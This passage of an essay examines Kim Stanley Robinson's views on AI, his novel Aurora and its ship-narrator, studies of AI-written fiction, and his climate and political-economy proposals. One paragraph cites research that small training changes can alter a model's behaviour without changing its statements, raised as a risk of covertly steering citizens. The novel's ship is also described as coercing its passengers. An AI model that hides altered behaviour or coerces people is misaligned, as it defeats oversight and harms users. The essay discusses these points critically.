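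The quantum computer is a weak justification for a conscious machine, however. It can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't also compute with enough time and memory. If running the right program is enough to produce consciousness, an ordinary computer could have it too, only more slowly, and if it isn't, more speed won't help. A few scientists, most famously Roger Penrose, think that consciousness depends on quantum physics itself, but Robinson did not appeal to that idea in these interviews. He told Paulson that with so much processing speed, "who's to say what consciousness really is?" That remark is hard to reconcile with his later complaint that people mistake very rapid computation for intelligence.

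In the kitchen scene, Devi complains that a large enough classical computer could have done everything the ship needs. The ship defends its quantum hardware as good at factoring numbers, which helps with navigation. Neither of them suggests that the hardware also helps give the ship a self.

Robinson dismissed the Bing chatbot's declaration of love as an echo of old stories. The same objection applies to the ship, which has also read many stories and says that it loved Devi. *Aurora by Kim Stanley Robinson* (2015), a review on the blog The Mumpsimus, suggests that the whole voyage might be a novel by an AI that has outlived human civilisation in about 2050 and has cast an AI as the hero. On that reading, the ship's tenderness is no better evidence of feeling than the chatbot's.

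If the voyage is real within the story, the ship works for generations to bring its passengers home and risks its own survival to do it. That is strong evidence of a lasting purpose, which the Bing conversation never provided, though a purpose doesn't prove that the ship feels anything. Robinson told Cokinos that he had written a narrator that "doubted it had a consciousness at all", and that the few characters who recognise it as a person have an interesting problem. The narrator's doubt seems to me the most believable part of the portrait.

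### A self made in company

The literary scholar Bruce Clarke offers a better explanation for the ship's mind than its processors. In *Neocybernetic Posthumanism and the AI Imaginary*, Clarke (2021) calls *Aurora* "a magnificent exception" to most stories about AI, in which a machine becomes intelligent, stops needing people and leaves them behind. HAL 9000 in *2001* ends the conversation with the astronaut he has locked out. The AI in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* goes off to talk to its own kind around another star, and Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, leaves her human boyfriend for a community of other AIs.

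In his account, the ship acquires a self by taking part in the lives of the people on board. Devi talks to it for years and gives it the task of telling their story, which requires it to understand them. It also needs a point of view, which gradually becomes a self. The ship partly agrees. It decides that its self may be only the narrative it is writing, then objects that it is bigger and more complex than that. Near the end, it defines love as a kind of attention, which Devi was the first to give it, and says that bringing her people home became "a labor of love" that gave its existence meaning.

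On this reading, the novel contradicts Robinson's prediction to Adam Ford that machines able to improve themselves would probably ignore us and move on. The ship has every chance to do so but heads for Earth instead. Clarke would explain that the ship's purposes came from its relationships, so leaving would have made no sense to it. This is a hopeful idea about how to bring up a machine, but the novel can't show that it would work, because Robinson chose the outcome.

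Clarke goes too far in calling the result a vision free of "paradigms of domination". A machine that locks people in and shouts at them at nearly painful volume is dominating them, even if it does so to stop a massacre. Clarke is more careful about real technology. He draws on the sociologist Elena Esposito to argue that the algorithms people deal with communicate without understanding anything, and that the ship is an older, purely literary kind of AI.

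Jo Lindsay Walton, a critic of science fiction, argues in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) that stories about the inner lives of machines have distracted readers from how machine learning works and whom it harms. Those harms include surveillance, lost jobs and the energy that data centres use. Walton also says that *Aurora* confuses two meanings of "intentionality". In philosophy, the word means being about something, as a thought can be about Paris, while in ordinary speech "intentional" means on purpose. The confusion matters because something can be about Paris without intending anything, as a map of the city is.

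Walton's complaint resembles one Robinson himself made to Nature, about bad fiction that anthropomorphizes AI, and *Aurora* does this at least partly. But the ship is a strange narrator with no single body or viewpoint, and much of its attention goes to failing equipment and sick soil. Readers learn a good deal about keeping a complicated machine running but very little about machine learning, which by 2015 was already the main way of building AI.

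### Could a machine write a novel?

Robinson told Seldon Crisis that he had partly been "poking fun at the idea that an AI could write a novel". But he would not rule it out if the AI had enough processing power, could learn and had good guidance from people about what to aim for. He said he believed in AIs writing novels far more than in humans going to the stars. That comparison is weak support for the idea, because he had told Cokinos that the difficulties of star travel add up to "the functional equivalent of an impossibility". Still, the remark was bolder than it sounds, because he also told Seldon Crisis that the chatbots of early 2023 were absurdly simplistic.

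*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the best test so far of how machine prose compares with that of trained writers. The researchers asked graduates of leading American writing programmes and three language models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one machine-made, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. Twenty-eight of the readers had the same graduate training as the writers, and 516 were college-educated members of the public.

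In one version of the test, the models had only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers had first trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of the author in question, for 30 of the authors. The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which convert to these approximate shares of choices:

| Machine text | Readers | Chose it for style | Chose it for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Trained writers | 29% | 27% |
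| Instructions only | General public | 51% | 57% |
| Further training on the author | Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| Further training on the author | General public | 80% | 70% |

Trained writers rejected ordinary chatbot prose nearly three times out of four, while the public slightly preferred it. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which ordinary readers often favoured machine writing and literary experts favoured human writing. After further training of the chatbot, the experts reversed their view and showed a modest preference for the quality of its writing, with a margin of error running from about 52% to 63%. The median cost of this training was $81 an author.

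The comparison favours the machine in one respect, because the human writers were imitating someone else and the model had just studied every book that person had published. It is weaker evidence about whether a machine can find a voice of its own. A bigger difference from the ship's task is that everyone received detailed instructions about what the passage should contain. Devi gave the ship no such help, and Robinson thought there was no algorithm for deciding what to include. A passage of 450 words also can't show whether a writer can sustain a plot and a set of characters for 400 pages.

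The models were old by the standards of late 2026, and researchers have since begun to evaluate whole novels. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports preliminary findings from one such project, in which the same model produced very different fiction depending on how people accessed it, what they asked for and how they organised the work. A poor novel may therefore reflect poor direction as much as a limit of the model. This supports Robinson's third condition, guidance from people. It also makes authorship harder to assign, because a person who plans the book, rejects bad chapters and asks for new ones has done some of the work that Devi left to the ship.

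*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations with chatbots and found that over a third involved making up fiction, from original stories to role play and erotica. Machines already write a great deal of fiction, including complete novels, but no study has shown that any of them has written a novel as good as *Aurora*.

If one did, it could not win a Nebula Award, which Robinson received for both *Red Mars* and *2312*. *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules*, from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), excludes any work that a language model has written "either wholly or partially". Authors who used one at any point in the writing must say so and face disqualification. An earlier wording excluded only works written wholly by a model and let voters judge the rest after disclosure. SFWA's president, Kate Ristau (2025), announced the stricter version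 in December 2025 in *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* and wrote of her hope for "human-created work". The rule reflects what the association values, not what machines can do. It also relies heavily on authors' honesty, because in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a leading detection program caught 97% of the ordinary chatbot passages but only 3% of those from the models with further training.

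## Why he puts climate and political economy first

Robinson has not published a novel since *The Ministry for the Future* came out in October 2020, largely because he has been busy talking about it. In *Kim Stanley Robinson won't read aloud his climate disaster scene*, Prengaman (2026) reports that Robinson has done more than 600 speaking events, about two a week for six years. The book contains his fullest account of what he wants people to work on: the climate, and political economy (the laws, ownership and institutions that determine who holds wealth and power).

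### A ministry for people not yet born

The novel opens with a heat wave in northern India. The electrical grid fails, the generators run out of fuel, and 20 million people die. Meanwhile, the countries that signed the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, have set up a small body in Zurich to speak for future generations. It has a modest budget and cannot give anyone orders. Its head, Mary Murphy, a former Irish foreign minister, spends much of the book trying to persuade central bankers to pay for a solution.

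Her main proposal is the carbon coin, a digital currency that central banks would create. They would pay one coin for each tonne of carbon dioxide that someone keeps out of the air or removes from it. A government could earn coins by leaving its oil in the ground, and a farmer could earn them by storing carbon in the soil. The banks would guarantee the coin a minimum value, so the owner of an oilfield could count on the payment. Taxes on burning carbon would add to the incentive to cut emissions. At first the bankers refuse, because they think their job is to keep prices stable. They agree only after years of further disasters.

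Computers do much of the paperwork in this scheme. They trace the coins so that rich people can't hide them, and they run a social network that its users own. But no machine works out how to save the climate. In *Aurora*, a ship's computer imposes the rule of law on its passengers, whereas officials in this book have to negotiate it, meeting by meeting. They do so partly under violent pressure from saboteurs, who bring down passenger jets with drones and make people afraid to fly.

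### Capitalism as a system of laws

In 2023, Robinson told Seldon Crisis that capitalism is "just a system of laws" and that people often change their laws. He was answering people who find it easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. He cited the New Deal and Europe's social democracies as past examples of such change.

He went further in a radio interview on 30 August 2026, Sustainability Now!'s *Speculations on Conjunctural Futures*, calling justice a technology. He compared it to software, reasoning that good hardware is useless when the software crashes. He admitted that he might have "blown the word up" by stretching "technology" so far.

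Robinson puts climate and political economy first because he thinks humanity already has most of the machines it needs but lacks good rules for using them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Kim Stanley Robinson on the Value of Science Fiction* (2026), quotes him saying that food, water, shelter, health care, education and electricity for everyone are "all possible technologically". If that is right, a superintelligence would mostly provide technical ability, which isn't in short supply.

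I think this is his best argument for the ranking, though it works better for poverty than for climate. People know how to build toilets, but nobody yet knows how to remove carbon dioxide from the air cheaply at the necessary scale. Robinson told Matey (2025) that no single method was adequate. Faster research could help a great deal with carbon removal.

The word "just" also obscures the difficulty that people who grew rich under the present laws have a great deal of influence over future ones. Robinson knows this, and told Sustainability Now! that law constrains power only when the rule of law holds, which it sometimes doesn't.

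His plan for petrostates shows what changing the rules might involve. He told Seldon Crisis that petrostates are countries that get at least half of their national income from selling fossil fuels, and estimated that about 2 billion people live in them. Their governments have promised to stop burning oil but would go bankrupt if they stopped selling it. Robinson put full compensation at roughly $500 trillion, more money than anyone has. He would therefore pay them less than full value and spread the payments over a century, since selling the oil would have taken about that long.

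Even without the reduction, $500 trillion over a century is $5 trillion a year, or about 4% of what the world economy now produces. At 5% interest, those payments would be worth about $99 trillion today, a fifth of the original figure. Central banks would create the money, and in return the petrostates would accept inspectors, spend it on green projects and give up some sovereignty.

Critics told Robinson that he might as well pay serial killers not to kill people. He conceded that paying the compensation would feel like giving in to extortion but said the alternative was worse. Inflation is a harder problem. Robinson points out that banks create money whenever they make a loan. But repaying the loan destroys that money, and nobody would repay the compensation.

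He would also limit inequality. He told Matey (2026) that the lowest income should be enough for a decent life and the highest no more than ten times that, with the same ratio for wealth. If $50,000 a year were enough, nobody would keep more than $500,000 a year. The limit on wealth is much more radical than the limit on income. If it allowed each person a few million dollars, no individual could own a controlling share of a large company such as Google, and somebody would have to decide who should own these companies.

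Matey defended "abundance", the slogan of an American movement for building more homes and clean power, and argued that increasing total wealth matters as well as dividing it. Robinson preferred "enough for all". He said "It matters what you call it", a view he also holds about artificial intelligence.

### Energy, talks and ice

On clean energy, he told Matey in 2026, "The game has been won. It's just not over yet." He reasoned that clean power now costs less than dirty power. He had been gloomier a year earlier, when he cited the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, who argues that new energy sources have so far added to fossil fuels instead of replacing them, and noted that people still put about 40 billion tons of carbon dioxide into the air each year.

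When solar panels are cheap, people choose them for new power plants, but the owners of a coal plant that is already paid for will keep running it as long as the electricity sells for more than the fuel and upkeep cost. Robinson wants treaties and central banks involved because cheap solar power alone doesn't stop those emissions.

He likes the annual UN climate talks, though he doesn't expect them to solve the problem. He described COP30 to Matey as a utopia that appears somewhere in the world for two weeks a year and then vanishes. He said that people who call the talks a failure are blaming a mirror for what it shows them. The decisions that count come afterwards, in legislatures, central banks and energy companies.

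His most unusual project is a plan to slow the ice in West Antarctica. If the West Antarctic Ice Sheet broke up, the sea could rise by about four metres. Its fastest-moving ice slides on water, and Robinson hopes engineers can pump the water out so that the ice settles on the rock and slows down. In a natural precedent, the Kamb Ice Stream almost stopped in the nineteenth century, apparently after the water beneath it drained elsewhere. He admits that the plan may be physically impossible, and told Matey in 2025 that some glaciologists flatly deny it could work.

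Davour (2026) reports in *Kan science fiction rädda klimatet?* that an engineer, Alex Luebke, read about the idea in *The Ministry for the Future* and asked the first glaciologist he could find whether it would work. The glaciologist, Sławek Tułaczyk, said he thought it would and that the idea was his. Robinson had consulted him for the book. Luebke now runs the Institute for Glacier Stewardship, a non-profit that is taking measurements on a glacier in Alaska, with Robinson as an adviser.

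Robinson's new nonfiction book, *The Best Journey in the World*, is about Antarctica. Feng (2026), in *Kim Stanley Robinson discusses his book 'The Best Journey in the World'*, says Robinson went there twice while researching his novels. Turner (2026), in *Davis author Kim Stanley Robinson's new adventure memoir*, presents the book as a call for attention to the climate crisis.

### What he calls a distraction

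In 2023, Robinson told Seldon Crisis that Mars was "a dangerous distraction", though he still liked the idea of a scientific station there. He objected to Elon Musk presenting the planet as a refuge, because people who believe they can move there may take less care of Earth. In early 2025, he told Matey that panic about falling birth rates was another way to distract people from climate change.

He came closest to saying the same about AI in that 2025 conversation, when Matey asked about using cheap solar power to desalinate seawater. Robinson worried about clean energy that "all gets burned on chasing AGI" while people still lack clean water and toilets. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.) This complaint is about electricity and whom it serves, whereas his complaint about Mars is mainly about attention.

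About 2 billion people lack safe drinking water at home. Supplying each of them with 50 litres of desalinated seawater a day, at 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, would take roughly 130 terawatt-hours a year, about a quarter of what data centres used in 2025. There is enough power for both. Switching off the data centres wouldn't supply the water, because these people would still need pipes, pumps and somebody to pay for them. This supports Robinson's wider view that the obstacle is political, but it weakens the complaint about AGI's electricity use.

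Robinson is also inconsistent about what counts as a distraction. He rejects environmentalists' long-standing objection that research on cooling the planet or saving glaciers gives governments an excuse to keep burning oil. He told Matey in 2026 that this objection made sense in the 1990s but that circumstances have changed, and that people should judge each project by its own costs and benefits. The same standard should apply to AI instead of dismissing the whole field as a distraction, because some uses may waste electricity and others may help to design a better battery.

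Robinson endorsed *More Everything Forever* (2025), in which the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker makes the broader case against Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence, space colonies and endless growth. According to the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Becker concludes that these futures are scientifically impossible and that even a mass extinction on Earth would be more pleasant than life on Mars. Robinson's endorsement doesn't commit him to every claim in the book. Another podcast, MaRS's *Infinity quest*, discusses whether trusting a superintelligent AI to fix the climate distracts people from fixing it themselves. Relying on AI in this way would closely parallel relying on the escape hatch, since in both cases the prospect of rescue makes present effort seem less urgent.

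Becker interviewed Robinson in April 2026 for Dreaming Against the Machine's *Science Fiction, with Kim Stanley Robinson*, about how science fiction shapes ideas about the future and about reasons for hope. Robinson's latest known remarks on AI are from the August interview with Sustainability Now!. He called himself "as confused as anyone" and said language models were doing things that surprised him. But he thought they were hitting their limits, and he called the industry a financial bubble whose collapse might take people's pensions with it. He doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI would ever manage to sell shares to the public.

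METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, which makes it hard to believe that they had hit a limit. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever. The sale doesn't refute the claim about a bubble, since investors overpay in every bubble. It may even make Robinson's worry about pensions more pressing, because pension funds can now buy the shares. For Robinson, then, AI is already partly a question of political economy.

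### Citizens with chatbots

Robinson does not reject AI tools. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future, accelerated* summarises a 2024 conversation in which he imagined citizens using generative AI to draft policy proposals. Taiwan already consults its citizens online, and chatbots could help people without legal training turn a complaint into a workable rule. Robinson called this "rapid-response governance" and warned that bad actors could "pervert it from the top".

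He had good reason to worry, because whoever runs the chatbot could make it steer thousands of people towards the same proposal, and the result would look like public opinion. The tampering might be hard to notice, since Baines and colleagues found that a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour while hardly affecting its statements. Citizens would need a way to test the system's behaviour and a choice of systems run by different people.

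### Whether worry about AI crowds out worry about the climate

A ranking of dangers matters most if people can attend to only one at a time. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as a benefit. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

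This is good evidence against the simplest distraction argument, but the experiments compared one worry about AI with another and did not measure whether such headlines reduce concern about the climate. They also measured what people felt just after reading a few headlines, whereas the distraction Robinson fears would build up over years of news coverage. And acting on both problems is harder than worrying about both, because a parliament that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. Robinson's own schedule is an example, since he told Sustainability Now! that his climate work had kept him from writing.

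AI also overlaps with climate and political economy. Finn describes a public debate over governing AI that ranges from data centres' heavy demand for water and power to the survival of humanity. An interest in chatbots may therefore lead someone to questions about energy, such as those raised at a hearing about a gas plant.

### The power bill

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (April 2026). That is about 1.7% of the world's total. In November, Asianet Newsable reported the agency's projection of 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, or about 3%. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

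Burning gas for electricity releases about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so if gas supplied all 1,000 terawatt-hours, it would produce 400 million tonnes, or 1% of the 40 billion that Robinson cites. Coal releases up to about a tonne per megawatt-hour, so an all-coal supply would produce up to about 2.5%. Data centres are therefore a real but small part of the climate problem, and someone who cared only about emissions would still look first at coal plants, cars and steelworks.

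The effect on what gets built may matter more. McKibben, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, describes developers installing their own gas turbines because they can't get a grid connection fast enough. He also notes that Google has signed up for two large solar farms in Texas, so gas isn't inevitable. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Naomi Klein says that Canada built plants to export liquefied natural gas, found less demand in Asia than it had hoped, and is now discussing data centres to use the gas. A turbine can run for decades, so one installed in a hurry in 2026 could still be producing emissions in 2050.

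The carbon coin in Robinson's programme would pay Canada to leave the gas in the ground, and the carbon tax would make the solar farm cheaper than the turbine. But Robinson can't treat AI as a separate and less important subject, because the companies building it are becoming some of the energy industry's most valuable customers.

### A treaty for machines

The institutions Robinson wants for the climate are also starting to appear in proposals for AI. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Robinson had told Matey that he admired the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future, a long list of promises to protect coming generations. An annex to that pact provides for an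 international scientific panel on AI.

Robinson told Seldon Crisis that the Paris Agreement has "no sheriff", unlike the World Trade Organization, whose rules carry penalties. He said it also needs every country's consent, which makes it slow and weak. But every country has agreed to its decisions, and each has promised to do more over time.

AI has no equivalent of either yet. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. The Next Web reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Most of the leading developers work in those two countries.

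The time it takes to reach an agreement may be a bigger obstacle for AI than for the climate. The first annual UN climate conference met in 1995, and Prengaman points out that no conference named the burning of fossil fuels as the cause until 2023. Governments could see the temperature rising throughout those 28 years and still had time to negotiate. If AI continues to improve at its present speed, an agreement that took even five years to write would cover systems very different from those it was meant for. The agreement would need inspectors with the power to update the rules, which is close to what Robinson proposed for the petrostates.
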